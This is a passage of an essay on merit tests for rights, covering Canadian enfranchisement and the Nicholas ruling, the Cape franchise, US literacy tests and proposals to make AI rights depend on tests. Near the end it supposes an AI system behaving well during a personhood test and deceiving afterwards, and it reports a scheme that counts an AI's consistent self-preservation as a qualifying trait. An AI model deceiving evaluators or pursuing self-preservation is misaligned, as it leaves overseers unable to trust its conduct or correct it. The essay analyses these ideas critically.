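The number of people enfranchised grew quickly in the twentieth century. In 1920 the Canadian Parliament gave officials the power to enfranchise people they judged fit, whether or not they had applied. It repealed this power in 1922 and restored a version of it in 1933. Kirkby has collected enfranchisement totals for several later periods. He describes the totals as imperfect, and they can't be added together because the periods overlap.

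| Years | People enfranchised |
|---|---|
| 1918–39 | 2,400 |
| 1948–58 | 4,005 |
| 1955–65 | 7,725 |
| 1965–75 | 5,425 |

Enfranchisements rose from about 110 a year between the wars to at least 700 a year around 1960. This rise does not prove that Native people had come to want what the government was offering, because most of the people counted had not chosen it. In 1955–65, 5,449 of the 7,725 people enfranchised, or about 70 percent, lost their status involuntarily, mostly as wives and children. The other 2,276 may include children covered by a parent's application.

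An application also does not show that someone valued the new status for itself. CFJC Today's *B.C. court gives parliament 10-month deadline to make Indian Act comply* (2025) reports that Sharon Nicholas's grandfather gave up his Indian status in 1944 to keep his children out of residential school. These government-funded boarding schools, mostly run by churches, separated Native children from their families and cultures. Nicholas's lawyer, Ryan Beaton, said that other people applied because they could not otherwise vote or own certain kinds of property.

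The government could raise the number of applications by making enfranchisement more attractive or by making life with Indian status worse. Macdonald tried the first approach in his 1884 reforms, with little effect. Nicholas's grandfather was responding to the second, and the state employees in Mozambique who applied for certificates to keep their jobs were in a similar position.

From 1960, people with Indian status could vote in federal elections without giving up that status, so later applicants for enfranchisement did not need it to vote. The government suspended involuntary enfranchisement in 1975, and Parliament abolished the whole process in 1985, when it brought the Indian Act into line with the equality guarantee in Canada's new Charter of Rights and Freedoms.

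### The grandchildren

Abolishing enfranchisement did not put families back where they would have been without it. The 1985 law created two main grades of entitlement to Indian status, under subsections 6(1) and 6(2) of the Act. A person entitled under 6(1) can pass status to a child whatever the other parent's status, but a person entitled under 6(2) generally can only if the other parent is also entitled. Entitlement therefore ends after two consecutive generations in which one parent lacks status, a rule known as the second-generation cut-off.

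An ancestor's enfranchisement could cause a family to lose status sooner. Barriston Law's *When Enfranchisement Outlives the Law* explains that two people with the same degree of First Nations ancestry could receive different grades of status because one of them had an enfranchised ancestor. ("First Nations" is the usual Canadian term for the peoples the Indian Act covers.) If each had a child with someone who had no status, only one of the children could register.

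Registration affects access to some health and education benefits. Grace Blake, a delegate to the Dene National Assembly in the Northwest Territories, said a child without status can also lose treaty recognition and a place on the band list (Bulowski, 2026, *Proposed changes to second generation cut-off are in Liberals’ hands*).

Nicholas and fifteen other people sued the federal government in 2021. Each had a parent, grandparent or great-grandparent who had applied for enfranchisement. The two sides paused the case while the government promised a new law, but its bill died when Parliament dissolved for the 2025 election. By then the government had conceded that the rules discriminated by race or ethnic origin and that it could not justify them. In August 2025 Justice Fitzpatrick of the British Columbia Supreme Court struck them down. She wrote that the "problematic exchange" of Indian status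 for full citizenship still affected the descendants of people who had made it.

The sixteen plaintiffs got relief at once, but the judge suspended the ruling for everyone else until 30 April 2026. She feared a "confusing patchwork" of rules across the country if the ruling took effect before Parliament acted, because a British Columbia court's order might not apply elsewhere. Parliament did not act in time. CBC's *Federal government asks B.C. court for more time to make Indian Act* (2026) reported in May that the government had asked for another six months. The ruling took effect on 13 June.

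Access to registration is now a patchwork. According to Indigenous Services Canada's *Addressing inequities in registration due to individual enfranchisement (Nicholas decision)*, a person with an enfranchised ancestor benefits from the ruling only if the family has a sufficient connection to British Columbia. The connection is sufficient if the applicant lives there, or if a parent or grandparent died while living there. Someone with an identical family history but no such connection has to wait. The ruling also leaves out people whose whole band gave up its status under a later version of the Act. According to Indigenous Services Canada's *Addressing enfranchisement of unmarried women in registration*, an earlier court decision, Hele, covers all women who applied for enfranchisement as unmarried adults between 1951 and 1985, and their descendants, which is a narrower group.

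Bill S-2, which the government introduced in May 2025, would remove the difference for everyone with a family history of enfranchisement. Indigenous Services Canada expects it to restore the entitlement of about 3,500 people and make about 6,200 newly eligible over thirteen years. The bill would also keep a voluntary way out of Indian status by letting people take their names off the register without a merit test.

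The dispute is mostly about the Senate's amendments to the bill in November 2025, made against the government's advice. They would also end the second-generation cut-off, so that one registered parent would always be enough for status. By February 2026 all four opposition parties in the House of Commons supported this change, but the governing Liberals wanted to consult First Nations further (paNOW, *Opposition parties back changes to status rules in Indian Act*, 2026). Senator Paul Prosper, who proposed the amendments, said in June that some 500 First Nations already supported them (Passafiume, *Senator, MP, advocate call on Ottawa to pass Indian Act status law*, 2026).

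In late October 2026 the bill was still in a House committee. On 22 October the committee's Liberal members voted against starting the detailed review required before a final vote, according to *Carney Government Regresses on Women's Rights* (2026), a news release from the Union of British Columbia Indian Chiefs, which supports the amended bill. The argument over the cut-off has also delayed the enfranchisement changes, which the government proposed. Indigenous Services Canada's *Bill S-2, An Act to amend the Indian Act (new registration entitlements)* confirms that affected applications from outside British Columbia remain on hold. Descendants are suing separately for damages for the benefits they missed, on behalf of an estimated 5,000 to 10,000 people.

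### What the vote cost

When the government paused the Nicholas case, it issued a joint statement with the plaintiffs' lawyers, which Indigenous Watchdog reproduced. The statement described Canadian citizenship and the vote as "basic entitlements" that enfranchised people had gained in return for their membership. Other Canadians had not given up their communities to get them.

The value of such a right depends a good deal on what a person already has. An enfranchised man would have had one vote among a great many in a federal election, while in the council of a small nation such as the Moravians, which had a few dozen families, he could affect how the community used its land and money. A man who turned down enfranchisement might therefore have cared a great deal about political rights and judged that he would have less say afterwards. The exchange could be a good one for someone who had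 already moved to a town and lost touch with his band. The Wyandots seem to have decided as a group that they had little left to protect.

In 1857, Canada could have let Native men become full citizens without leaving their people. It let some Native men vote without giving up their status from 1886 to 1898, and it has let everyone with Indian status do so in federal elections since 1960. Governments can have reasons to make people choose. Many countries have required immigrants to renounce their old citizenship, and a government may not want people to vote on taxes they don't pay or laws they don't have to obey. The Minnesota justices argued along these lines about the Red Lake voters. But Canada made Native men choose in order to reduce the number of people who belonged to separate nations.

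The harder problem is that the applicant's descendants also bore the consequences. Parents often make large decisions for their children, such as emigrating or changing the family's nationality, and Nicholas's grandfather acted for his children's sake. But he could not have weighed what his decision would mean under registration rules that Parliament wrote forty years later, and his descendants could not reverse it. If the law had let each child choose again at twenty-one, a parent's application would have done much less harm, and the government would have had better evidence of whether people wanted the new status.

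Changing the register can't give families back everything they lost. Some First Nations worry that newly registered people will claim benefits without any real connection to the community, and Kirkby points out that a nation that accepts more members has less land and money for each. The Mohawk council of Kahnawake tightened its membership rules after an earlier reform in 2017. Kahsennenhawe Sky-Deer, an elected member of the council, acknowledged that women had suffered discrimination since 1869 but said that Canada "should not be dictating belonging and identity".

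## Could a fairly run test have been acceptable?

A defender of merit tests can accept nearly all of this evidence and still support such tests in principle. Louisiana's registrars cheated, Belgian officials inspected people's cooking pots, and Canada demanded far too much in exchange for full citizenship. The defender can blame the people who designed and ran those tests, and argue that a government that set clear criteria, tested everyone and marked honestly would have done nothing wrong. This claim is hard to check because few colonial governments tried anything of the kind. The Cape Colony, in what is now South Africa, came closest.

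### One rule for every man at the Cape

From 1854 a man of any race could vote in the Cape if he was at least twenty-one and either occupied property worth £25 or earned a minimum salary. Nobody was exempt, so this was an ordinary voting qualification, like Mill's, not a merit test for civil status. In *Liberalism in the Cape in the 19th and 20th Centuries*, Trapido argues that its purpose was to restore stability and British authority. A rebellion in 1851 among the Khoi, an Indigenous people of the Cape, had persuaded some officials to give the vote to property owners. The attorney general, William Porter, said he would rather meet a Khoi man at the polls than in the wilds with a gun.

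Officials still had to decide what a man's house and land were worth. Locally appointed officers called field cornets helped draft the voters' roll, and a civil commissioner appointed by the central government had the final say. Trapido found that some field cornets in the eastern districts were hostile to African voters and others were helpful. Registration committees with African and white members took up applicants' cases, often with a local lawyer. The white members were usually traders who made their living from the crops African farmers sold, so they wanted those farmers to have political influence. White commercial farmers wanted Africans to work for wages instead of competing with them, and tended to oppose African voting.

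The Cape parliament began to tighten the voting qualification in 1887, when it stopped counting communally held land. Most Africans held land this way, and *African Resistance to the 1887 Parliamentary Voters' Registration Act* (Visser, 2022) argues that the change therefore amounted to an implicit racial qualification. Complaints reached London, where an MP asked whether the registration bill was "really a Disfranchising Bill" (Hansard). That year Cecil Rhodes, the mining magnate and politician, told the Cape parliament that "the native is to be treated as a child and denied the franchise".

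In 1892, when Rhodes was prime minister, a new Act raised the property requirement to £75 and required new voters to write their name, address and occupation. The Spectator reported that the bill passed its second reading by 45 votes to 20. It let existing voters of any race keep the vote as long as they stayed in the same electoral division, which was fairer than Louisiana's grandfather clause. But Jan Hofmeyr, who led the main Afrikaner party, hoped the bill would bring "closer union between the two great sections of the white population". Two years later the Glen Grey Act introduced individual landholding in certain African districts but did not let that land count towards the voting qualification, whatever it was worth.

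The 1903 voters' roll, the first to record every voter's race, helps show the effect of these laws. *Cecil Rhodes distorted politics in South Africa long before apartheid* (De Kadt and Wehner, 2023) estimates that 10,000 to 15,000 people, mostly black or of mixed ancestry, lost the vote between 1891 and 1903. Without the laws, there would have been 50 to 75 percent more voters of colour, which implies that about 20,000 remained on a roll of 135,457. The missing voters could have changed the result in 42 percent of the races in the 1904 election. According to *The Tools of Racial Disenfranchisement*, a later analysis of the same roll, the higher property requirement had the largest effect. The restriction that excluded the most people therefore measured wealth, which is a poor guide to how well someone would vote.

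The effect of the 1887 law was probably smaller than historians once thought. Nyika and Fourie (2020), in *Black Disenfranchisement in the Cape Colony, c.1887–1909*, matched surnames on successive rolls to count black voters. They put the number who lost the vote at about a tenth of the 30,000 usually claimed, and suggest that black voters' resistance kept many on the roll. Fourie, in *What did Sol Plaatje Find on his Journey through South Africa?*, adds that black politicians organized to register those who still qualified, and that thousands were still voting in 1909.

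The Cape joined the Union of South Africa in 1910, and the other colonies refused to adopt its franchise. In 1930 the Union's parliament gave the vote to white women only, and in 1931 it removed the remaining qualifications for white voters. This exemption turned the Cape's colour-blind rule into a racial test, though the requirements for black voters had not changed. In *African politics and the Cape African franchise, 1926-1936*, Rich links the defence of the franchise to better-off eastern Cape farmers, led by D. D. T. Jabavu and the Cape Native Voters Association. They lost in 1936, when a law moved African voters to a separate roll that elected three white members. Parliament removed voters of mixed ancestry from the common roll in the 1950s.

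Thousands of black men voted under the Cape system for some eighty years, while the neighbouring colonies excluded almost all black men, and a defender of the test can fairly point this out. But the Cape also shows that honest examiners are not enough, because legislators could change the standard whenever too many people they wanted to exclude met it. They held back only when it suited them. Trapido notes that the attack on the franchise stopped for a time after 1895, when the two main white parties fell out and both needed African votes.

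### American law gives up on the fair test

American judges first distinguished between vague tests and clear ones. Alabama had required voters to "understand and explain" a constitutional article. vLex's *Literacy Test* describes how a lower court rejected this requirement because registrars had so much discretion, and how the Supreme Court affirmed that ruling in 1949. Ten years later, the justices considered a plain reading test.

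Louise Lassiter, a Black citizen of North Carolina, refused to take the state's literacy test in 1957, and the registrar turned her away. She argued that the state had no right to distinguish between literate and illiterate citizens. Gillman, Graber and Whittington explain in *Lassiter v. Northampton County Bd. of Elections* that she did not accuse officials of applying the test unfairly, partly because the law was so new. In 1959 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the test. Nineteen states then had some kind of literacy requirement, including New York and Massachusetts. Justice William Douglas accepted that people who could not read might vote intelligently, but he thought a state could reasonably require voters to be able to read because newspapers and books carried much of the political debate. He also called literacy "neutral on race".

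Lassiter did raise one problem of fairness. White voters who had registered decades earlier under the state's grandfather clause might still be voting without ever having taken the test. The justices left that question for another case.

The U.S. Supreme Court took a different view of neutrality in *Gaston County v. United States* (1969). The Voting Rights Act of 1965 had suspended tests wherever fewer than half of adults had registered or voted in 1964. Gaston County, also in North Carolina, sued to reinstate its test. It had to prove that the test had not had the purpose or effect of denying anyone the vote because of race in the previous five years.

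The county's record was much better than Louisiana's. In 1962 it had required every voter, white or Black, to register again, and its registrars asked applicants only to copy one of three sentences from the state constitution. This was even simpler than the test Mill had proposed. The justices accepted that the county had carried out the registration impartially.

The county lost the case because of its schools. Nearly half of its voting-age population had been of school age between 1908 and 1929. In those years the county paid Black teachers between a fifth and a half of what it paid white teachers. In 1919, 98 percent of white teachers qualified for a regular state certificate, compared with 5 percent of Black teachers. The rest held a permit that the state described as a stopgap until someone competent could take over. Many Black children went to one-room wooden schools without desks.

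Justice John Harlan concluded that impartial testing "would serve only to perpetuate these inequities in a different form". Better schools for Black children would not help their parents. Nicholas Katzenbach, the attorney general in 1965, had made the same point to Congress about clearing the voter rolls and testing everyone. He said that years of denying Black people an equal education would become the excuse for denying them the vote.

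One lower-court judge, Oliver Gasch, thought this reasoning would stop every Southern state from ever winning back its test through the procedure Congress had provided, because they had all segregated their schools. Harlan replied that a county could still show that its schools had not affected people's ability to pass. Gaston's only evidence was the testimony of a Black headmaster, who said that any local school could have taught a child to read well enough. He had arrived in 1932, long after many of the county's Black adults had left school.

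The ruling has two limits. The justices did not know how many people had failed for lack of schooling, and because the test was so easy, the number may have been small. They knew that some Black applicants had failed and that others had not tried, and they inferred the rest from the state of the schools. Harlan also left open what should happen if no government had caused the difference in literacy. His argument applies to a state that tests people it has failed to teach, so it would weaken as people educated in equal schools reached adulthood.

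Congress banned literacy tests nationwide in 1970, initially for five years. Arizona wanted to keep its test, but in *Oregon v. Mitchell* (1970) all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices upheld the ban, although they disagreed sharply about the rest of the law. Hugo Black, who had dissented in the Gaston case, pointed to unequal schooling in both North and South and to higher voter registration in states without tests.

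The other justices' reasons, reprinted in Gillman, Graber and Whittington's *Oregon v. Mitchell*, also differed. Douglas, whose 1959 argument had relied on newspapers, now said that radio and television could keep people who could not read well informed. Three justices noted that people took the effects of poor schooling with them when they moved to another state. Harlan acknowledged that Congress lacked evidence of specific abuses, but thought that literacy tests "unduly lend themselves to discriminatory application, either conscious or unconscious".

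Harlan's reason is the most direct answer to the defender. He did not deny that a test could be run fairly, but he thought Congress could ban all of them because officials would so often run them unfairly, and voters could not rely on getting an honest one. The principle in Lassiter's case survived because the Court did not hold literacy tests unconstitutional in themselves, but Congress made the ban permanent in 1975.

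One of the opinions in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Virginia v. U. S.* (1975) pointed out that Black registration in Virginia was 10 percent below white registration while the state had its test, compared with a nationwide gap of 11.5 percent in 1966. The Virginia test may therefore have added little to the gap. But the national figure included Southern states whose own tests had ended only a year earlier, so it was a poor guide to what the gap would have been without tests.

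### Independence and legal capacity without an examination

In December 1960 the United Nations General Assembly rejected the idea that a whole people had to qualify for self-government. It declared in Resolution 1514 that inadequate political, economic, social or educational preparedness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence". The vote was 89 to none, with nine abstentions, including Portugal, Belgium, Britain and the United States.

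Defenders of colonial tutelage could point to the Congo, where the army mutinied within a week of independence that summer. The country had very few university graduates, and its new leaders had little experience of government. But the Belgians had decided how many Congolese went to university, and a delay would have let them decide when the country was ready. The resolution took that decision away from the ruler. It concerned peoples, not individuals, so it did not settle whether a newly independent state could test its own voters.

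The 2006 UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities does concern individuals. Article 12 requires countries to recognize that disabled people have legal capacity "on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life". Legal capacity means being able to hold rights and exercise them, for example by signing a contract or refusing medical treatment. Countries must also give people access to the support they need to use it, such as documents in plain language or a trusted person who explains the choices. If American officials had taken this approach to Native land, they would have offered landholders independent advice about mortgages and taxes instead of judging their competence.

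Lawyers disagree about whether any capacity test is compatible with Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. Many countries use a functional test, which asks whether a person can understand and weigh the information relevant to a particular decision. In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention rejected these tests. It argued that authorities apply them in a discriminatory way to disabled people, and that using them means assuming an assessor can accurately judge how another person's mind works. The committee wants governments to replace guardianship with support in making decisions, and it does not accept poor decision-making ability as a reason to take away someone's vote.

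Some governments read the article less strictly. When Canada ratified the convention, it declared that Article 12 allowed one person to decide for another in appropriate circumstances. Critics of the committee's view ask what support can mean for someone who is unconscious or severely delirious. The committee answers that others should follow the best interpretation of what the person would want. Somebody still has to decide that the person can't speak for themselves, so a judgement about capacity seems hard to avoid in extreme cases. But such a judgement can be limited to one decision and a short time, and it can apply to anyone who is unconscious. The colonial tests placed millions of people who were plainly able to speak for themselves under lasting restrictions.

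### Should voters have to show that they are competent?

The American philosopher Jason Brennan has revived Mill's argument about voting without its colonial parts. In *Against Democracy* (2016) he compares voters to a jury. If jurors convict someone after ignoring the evidence, they wrong the defendant, who has a right to a competent decision. Elections, like trials, lead to decisions that the state enforces on people who cannot opt out, so Brennan concludes that citizens have a similar right to a competent electorate. He is open to several ways of giving better-informed people more political power, including a test of basic political knowledge that everyone would have to take.

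Brennan regards the Southern literacy tests as bad-faith measures that do not discredit the principle. He asks critics to compare a realistic version of his system with democracy as it really works, since both would have flaws and abuses. If a test produced worse government than universal suffrage, his argument would give no reason to adopt it.

The comparison with juries is imperfect because a single juror can have a large effect on a verdict, while one vote hardly ever changes an election. An election's result depends on how well the whole electorate decides, and ignorant votes might cancel each other out. Brennan replies that uninformed voters tend to make the same mistakes, so their errors add up.

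A harder problem is that poorer and less educated people would fail the test more often. Brennan doubts that this would hurt them much, because voters often misjudge which policies would help them and mostly try to vote for the good of the country. He would rather address the causes of their disadvantage directly. But Naidu found that Black schools in the American South lost teachers after Black voters lost the vote, which is evidence that the remaining voters did not look after everyone else. A modern country with strong courts might do better, but it would be risking the interests of the people it excluded.

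David Estlund, another American philosopher, objects even to an accurate test. In *Democratic Authority* (2008) he asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He accepts that some people know more about politics than others and might govern better, but denies that this entitles them to rule.

Estlund thinks nobody may rule others without a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept. Suppose only people who passed a knowledge test could vote, and the government adjusted their numbers to match the population by race, sex and class. A reasonable person could still suspect that those who passed shared some other, unidentified bias. Under equal voting, nobody has to accept that their neighbours are fitter to rule than they are.

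A critic can also ask what makes an ignorant majority boss. Estlund answers partly that equal voting is the natural starting point, because it makes no insulting comparisons, and that any departure from it needs a special justification. He also requires democratic decisions to be better than choosing at random. The dispute therefore depends on how badly electorates perform and whether an equal say needs as much justification as an unequal one. Brennan thinks it does, because he treats equal and unequal voting as tools to be judged by their results.

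### Refusing to grade people

People often say that human beings are equals because they can reason and make choices, but some people reason and choose much better than others. The political philosopher Ian Carter starts from this puzzle. The philosopher John Rawls suggested that everyone above a minimum level of these abilities counts equally, just as every point inside a circle is equally inside it. This leaves open why the differences above the minimum should not matter.

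Carter argues in *Respect and the Basis of Equality* (2011) that people who have at least the minimum capacities of an agent are owed "opacity respect", which means declining to grade those capacities any further. On this view, a government that ranks its citizens by their ability to reason before assigning their basic rights fails to respect them, even if the ranking is correct.

Carter's view accounts for a wrong that the other objections miss. If the decision was unfair, the Belgian official who inspected Benoît C.'s house wronged him by refusing the card. On Carter's view, the official had already wronged him by examining his private life to decide what legal treatment he deserved, and would have done so even if Benoît C. had passed. João Albasini objected in much the same way in Mozambique, although he could easily have met the standard.

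The best objection to Carter is that someone has to assess people's capacities to find out who is above the minimum. Colonial governments claimed that whole peoples were below it, still in a kind of childhood, as Mill had written. An official who believed this could accept Carter's principle and carry on as before. To answer this, Carter needs the minimum to be low enough that ordinary adults plainly meet it without an examination. The colonial claim is then false, because anyone who could apply for a certificate of assimilation and defend the application could obviously reason and choose.

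Even with a low minimum, infants and people with the most profound intellectual disabilities may not qualify for opacity respect, although Article 12 protects disabled people without any minimum. Carter can say both groups have strong claims to care and protection for other reasons, but this is a weaker kind of equality than the convention promises.

People also often grade one another without disrespect. Patients, for example, want their surgeons to have been tested for competence. Carter accepts that opacity is appropriate only in some relationships, above all when the state deals with people as citizens. Whether his argument applies to a test therefore depends on what the test is for.

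### Tests for a power and tests for basic standing

A surgeon's licence gives its holder a specific power that could harm other people, as do public office and, to a much smaller degree, a vote. Basic standing is what a person needs to live under the law on the same terms as others. It covers most of civil status, from owning property to being safe from forced labour. Someone who fails a surgical examination still has basic standing, whereas an African who failed the Portuguese test remained liable to forced labour.

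| Argument | Test for a specific power | Test for basic standing |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting others from incompetence (Mill, Brennan) | Supports a test, more strongly as the power grows | Gives little support, because most of these rights concern the holder's own life |
| Unequal schooling (Gaston County) | Rules out a test that depends on schooling the state denied | Applies in the same way, with worse results for those who fail |
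| Risk of biased examiners (Harlan) | Favours clear tests, or none | Applies more strongly, because a mistake costs more |
| "What makes you boss?" (Estlund) | Counts against tests for voters, less against tests for offices that voters control | Also counts against guardianship of adults who can decide for themselves |
| Opacity respect (Carter) | Allows tests for skilled work; unclear for voting | Rules out a test for anyone above the minimum |
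| Equal legal capacity (Article 12) | Rules out capacity tests for voting, on the UN committee's reading | Requires support instead of exclusion, with disagreement about extreme cases |

The argument about incompetence is the only one in the table that favours testing, and it hardly applies to basic standing. A man who owns land or moves to another district mostly affects himself and his family. If he makes bad bargains, the government can regulate the buyers, offer him advice or let him choose a restriction on sale, all without giving him a lesser legal status. For basic standing, the defender's reply fails even if the examiners are honest and the schools are equal.

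Voting is harder because it belongs partly to both categories. The case for a simple test is strongest in a country where everyone has had a decent education, nobody has recently been excluded, and courts protect people who cannot vote. None of the governments described here met those conditions, so their history does not refute that case. Estlund's argument would still count against it, and so might Carter's.

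But a vote also lets people defend their other rights. De Kadt and Wehner describe the Cape's Glen Grey Act as the backbone of the 1913 Land Act and of the later policy of setting aside separate areas for black people. The men who lost their votes in the 1890s lost some of their power to oppose such laws. Failing a voting test leaves a person without a vote to change the test, whereas people without a surgeon's licence can still vote for the legislators who regulate surgery.

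## Proposals to make AI rights depend on conduct or ability

No AI system currently has legal rights of its own, including basic standing. Most legal systems distinguish between subjects, which can hold rights and duties, and objects, which can't. In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) found that every jurisdiction that had ruled on this treated AI systems as objects. If a chatbot or a self-driving car harms someone, courts look for a responsible company or user, and the US Patent Office rejects applications that list an AI as the inventor. AI systems are therefore property by default, and there is no test they could pass to change that status.

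### Laws that rule out a test

Some American states have tried to make this status permanent. According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), legislators in twelve states have introduced bills against AI personhood since 2022, and Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted them. Idaho's bill came first, before the release of ChatGPT, when the public debate was mostly about environmentalism and animal rights. Newer bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin declare that AI systems are not sentient and bar them from such things as marrying, owning property or holding corporate office.

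Under these laws, no ability would help an AI system gain rights. Thaddeus Claggett, the Ohio bill's sponsor, told reporters that a donkey's ability to speak would not make it human. He bases his argument on the religious doctrine that God made only humans in his image.

The laws change little for now, because AI systems have no rights to lose. They mainly stop judges from recognizing AI personhood in future cases. AI Frontiers calls them premature because a statute cannot settle a scientific dispute about consciousness, and it suggests narrower bans, such as one on AI voting. But it agrees that today's large language models probably shouldn't be legal persons. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* objects that a rule reserving personhood for genetic humans can't explain why corporations are legal persons. Legislators could reply that states create corporations for their own convenience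 and can abolish them, which is not true of human beings.

### Creating a person and recognizing one

Lawyers similarly distinguish a corporation, which exists because a state registered it, from a human being, a "natural person" who exists whether or not anyone has registered them. A birth certificate only records that the person exists.

Alexander and colleagues point out that "giving rights" to an AI system could mean creating a legal person or recognizing a person who already exists. Lawmakers who create a legal person can choose whichever rights suit them and later take them back, but when they recognize an existing person, they have to ask what that person deserves. Alexander and colleagues therefore reject the idea of giving AI systems corporate status first and "upgrading" them later, because registering a company doesn't show that a natural person exists.

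They would keep treating today's AI systems as legal objects. But they expect this to become awkward as machines grow more humanlike, because people may want to marry companion robots or leave them money, and the law does not allow either with an object. Their argument is about keeping the law consistent and does not assume that AI systems have feelings.

### Alexander and Simon's six criteria

Heather Alexander, a human rights lawyer, and Jonathan Simon, a philosopher, returned to the subject in October 2026. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* suggests a list of conditions that might qualify an AI system as a natural person. Alexander and Simon leave open whether each condition is necessary. They take no position on whether anyone should build such systems, and they don't think existing language models would qualify.

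Four of the criteria a system might need to meet come from philosophical accounts of what a person is: sufficient reasoning ability, autonomy, an identity that lasts over time, and sentience or consciousness. The other two, which concern morality, are "a robust inclination to act in accordance with appropriate moral principles" and the ability to make and keep promises.

Several of these words mean more in law and philosophy than in computer science. Engineers usually measure reasoning by whether a system can solve problems. The philosopher Immanuel Kant thought reasoning also involved taking responsibility for one's decisions, so a system could score highly on every benchmark without reasoning in his sense. Engineers might call a system autonomous if it is intelligent, can affect its surroundings and has stable goals. Alexander and Simon add that an autonomous person can answer for what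 they do, which may require some sense of right and wrong.

Identity matters because nobody can hold a person to a promise unless the same person is still there when it falls due. This is a problem for language models because one trained model runs as a vast number of short-lived, overlapping copies on different computers, and it is hard to say which of them made the promise. Alexander and Simon think a robot would be an easier case if it kept its memory and did all its thinking on its own hardware, shared that hardware with no other system, and could not be backed up.

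Sentience may be the hardest criterion to test. Scientists have no agreed signs of it in machines, and they disagree about whether the right kind of computation could produce feelings or only a living brain can.

Alexander and Simon say that states would have to devise a fair, science-based procedure, and that lawmakers would choose the final criteria, the measurable signs of each and how to apply them. They do not name an examiner. They compare this with the decisions states already make about fetuses, brain death and animals, but warn that the comparisons are imperfect. Until scientists agree, officials could use rules for deciding under uncertainty. The test's strictness would depend almost entirely on these choices, because "robust inclination" leaves as much to an official's judgement as "good conduct" did in the Portuguese colonies.

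A system that met the criteria would receive a legal identity, as a newborn child does, which would give it access to fundamental rights. Alexander and Simon insist that the state would be acknowledging a fact, not granting a favour. Someone is still a person even if a government refuses to issue their papers or takes them away.

This is hard to reconcile with the criterion about moral inclination. A habitual liar is still a natural person, and no human has to show good character to get a birth certificate. Alexander and Simon answer in part that the moral criteria overlap with the others, because a being that reasons and acts autonomously in the full sense can already take responsibility. But a being can be able to act morally without being inclined to, like the liar who could keep promises but chooses not to.

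Alexander and Simon also give a practical reason. They hope that AI persons would commit to reporting on themselves, and such commitments would be worthless from a system that broke its word. They add that systems nobody can align with human values would probably not be candidates at all. These are sensible reasons for caution, but they concern how dangerous a system is, not whether it is a person. Alexander and Simon also recognize that excluding systems might make them more hostile.

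The same tension arises after recognition. If personhood is a fact and the state cannot revoke it, a system that passed and later began to deceive people would remain a person, as a human fraudster does. But officials could say that its good behaviour had always been an act, so it had never met the criteria and they had recognized it by mistake. They could well be right, because a deceptive system would have a strong reason to behave well during the test. Correcting the mistake would still have the same effect on the system as revocation. A legislature that adopted these criteria would need to decide who could reopen a case, on what evidence and for how long after recognition.

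### Self-published schemes with levels

In *AI Legal Personhood*, P. A. Lopez of the AI Rights Institute proposes a more detailed test for a status called Digital Entity. Lopez wants to avoid the question of consciousness, so an AI system would earn the status through its behaviour. Assessors would watch a system for months to see whether it consistently tried to preserve itself, understood contracts and property, and kept its commitments even when nobody seemed likely to enforce them.

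A successful system would register with "designated authorities", buy liability insurance and receive a certificate. It would gain protection from arbitrary deletion and the rights to choose its work, earn money and own property. In return, it would pay for its own computing, answer for the harm it caused and take no part in politics. Newly certified systems would at first face restrictions, such as limits on transaction size.

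Lopez doesn't say who the assessors would be or provide for an appeal. A system that merely carried out human commands would fail the assessment. A certified system would lose its status immediately for lobbying a politician, but for committing a crime it would usually face only isolation from networks and limits on its resources.

Moosbrugger proposes a shorter scale of four levels of rights, from "Tool" to "Full Person". Candidates would undergo a five-part assessment of criteria including lasting identity, continuous memory and accountable behaviour. The framework is meant to work under existing law, but Moosbrugger's summaries of it mention neither an examiner nor an appeal.

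The preprint *Ethically Enslaving AI* (2025) proposes sorting AI systems into five tiers. Examiners would score each system from 0 to 1 on consciousness, self-awareness and agency, and the lowest of the three results would decide its tier. A system that reached tier 3 for self-awareness but only tier 2 for consciousness and agency would be in tier 2.

| Tier | What qualifies a system | Legal position |
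|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool | Nothing | Property without protection |
| 2. Agent | Making some decisions within set limits | Property; the owner's liability grows with its autonomy |
| 3. Sentient system | Being able to feel harm and benefit | Property, with protection like that of an animal |
| 4. Slave | Being able to operate without human direction | Property, but protected from deactivation and destruction |
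| 5. Second-class citizen | Matching an average adult's consciousness, self-awareness and agency | Free, with most civil rights but no vote, and no offspring without government permission |

Government regulators would run the assessments, with independent oversight and published results. They would repeat the assessments, so a system could move down as well as up. They would also handle disputes about rights, but the preprint does not describe an appeal to anyone else.

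The fourth tier is deliberately offensive. *Ethically Enslaving AI* presents it as a temporary stage and argues that the word "slave" would create pressure for something better. It concedes that systems in this tier might resemble humans closely enough to deserve human rights, but would still keep them as property on the grounds that the public will probably not be ready for anything else. The scheme then withholds rights because of other people's attitudes rather than the system's abilities.

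The legal scholar Nadia Banteka would reverse this kind of ladder. *Examining Batenka's Legal Personhood Framework for Models* quotes Banteka's argument that the law should grant rights more restrictively as AI systems become more autonomous and aware. The most capable systems are also the hardest to control, so a government worried mainly about safety could reasonably prefer Banteka's order to Lopez's.

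### Rights that do not have to be earned

Many supporters of AI rights would not make those rights depend on good behaviour. According to Alexander and Simon, the philosopher Jeff Sebo is among those who think sentience or consciousness may be enough for personhood. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks some form of consciousness is necessary and a humanlike form is sufficient. On these views, a conscious system that broke its promises would have the same claim to rights as one that kept them.

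Alexander and Simon doubt that sentience is enough for personhood in their sense, which involves being answerable for one's actions. They point out that animals can have legal protection without being persons. But a sentient AI system with only that kind of protection would still be somebody's property, which supporters of this view may find unacceptable.

Someone would still have to find out which systems were conscious. Schwitzgebel, in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, expects that developers may soon build systems without being able to tell whether they are persons or fall far short. Treating these systems as persons risks sacrificing human interests for machines that have no interests worth the sacrifice, while refusing to do so risks terrible wrong to real persons. A test of conduct wouldn't solve this, since a system that feels nothing might behave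 perfectly and one that suffers might behave badly.

Other critics worry about what any such test would mean for people. Fasel's *Robot Rights without Human Frights* argues that the main threat to human status comes from basing an AI system's entitlements on its individual characteristics, which also vary among humans. The Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* raises a related concern about attitudes to people with disabilities, and recommends treating AI as a tool.

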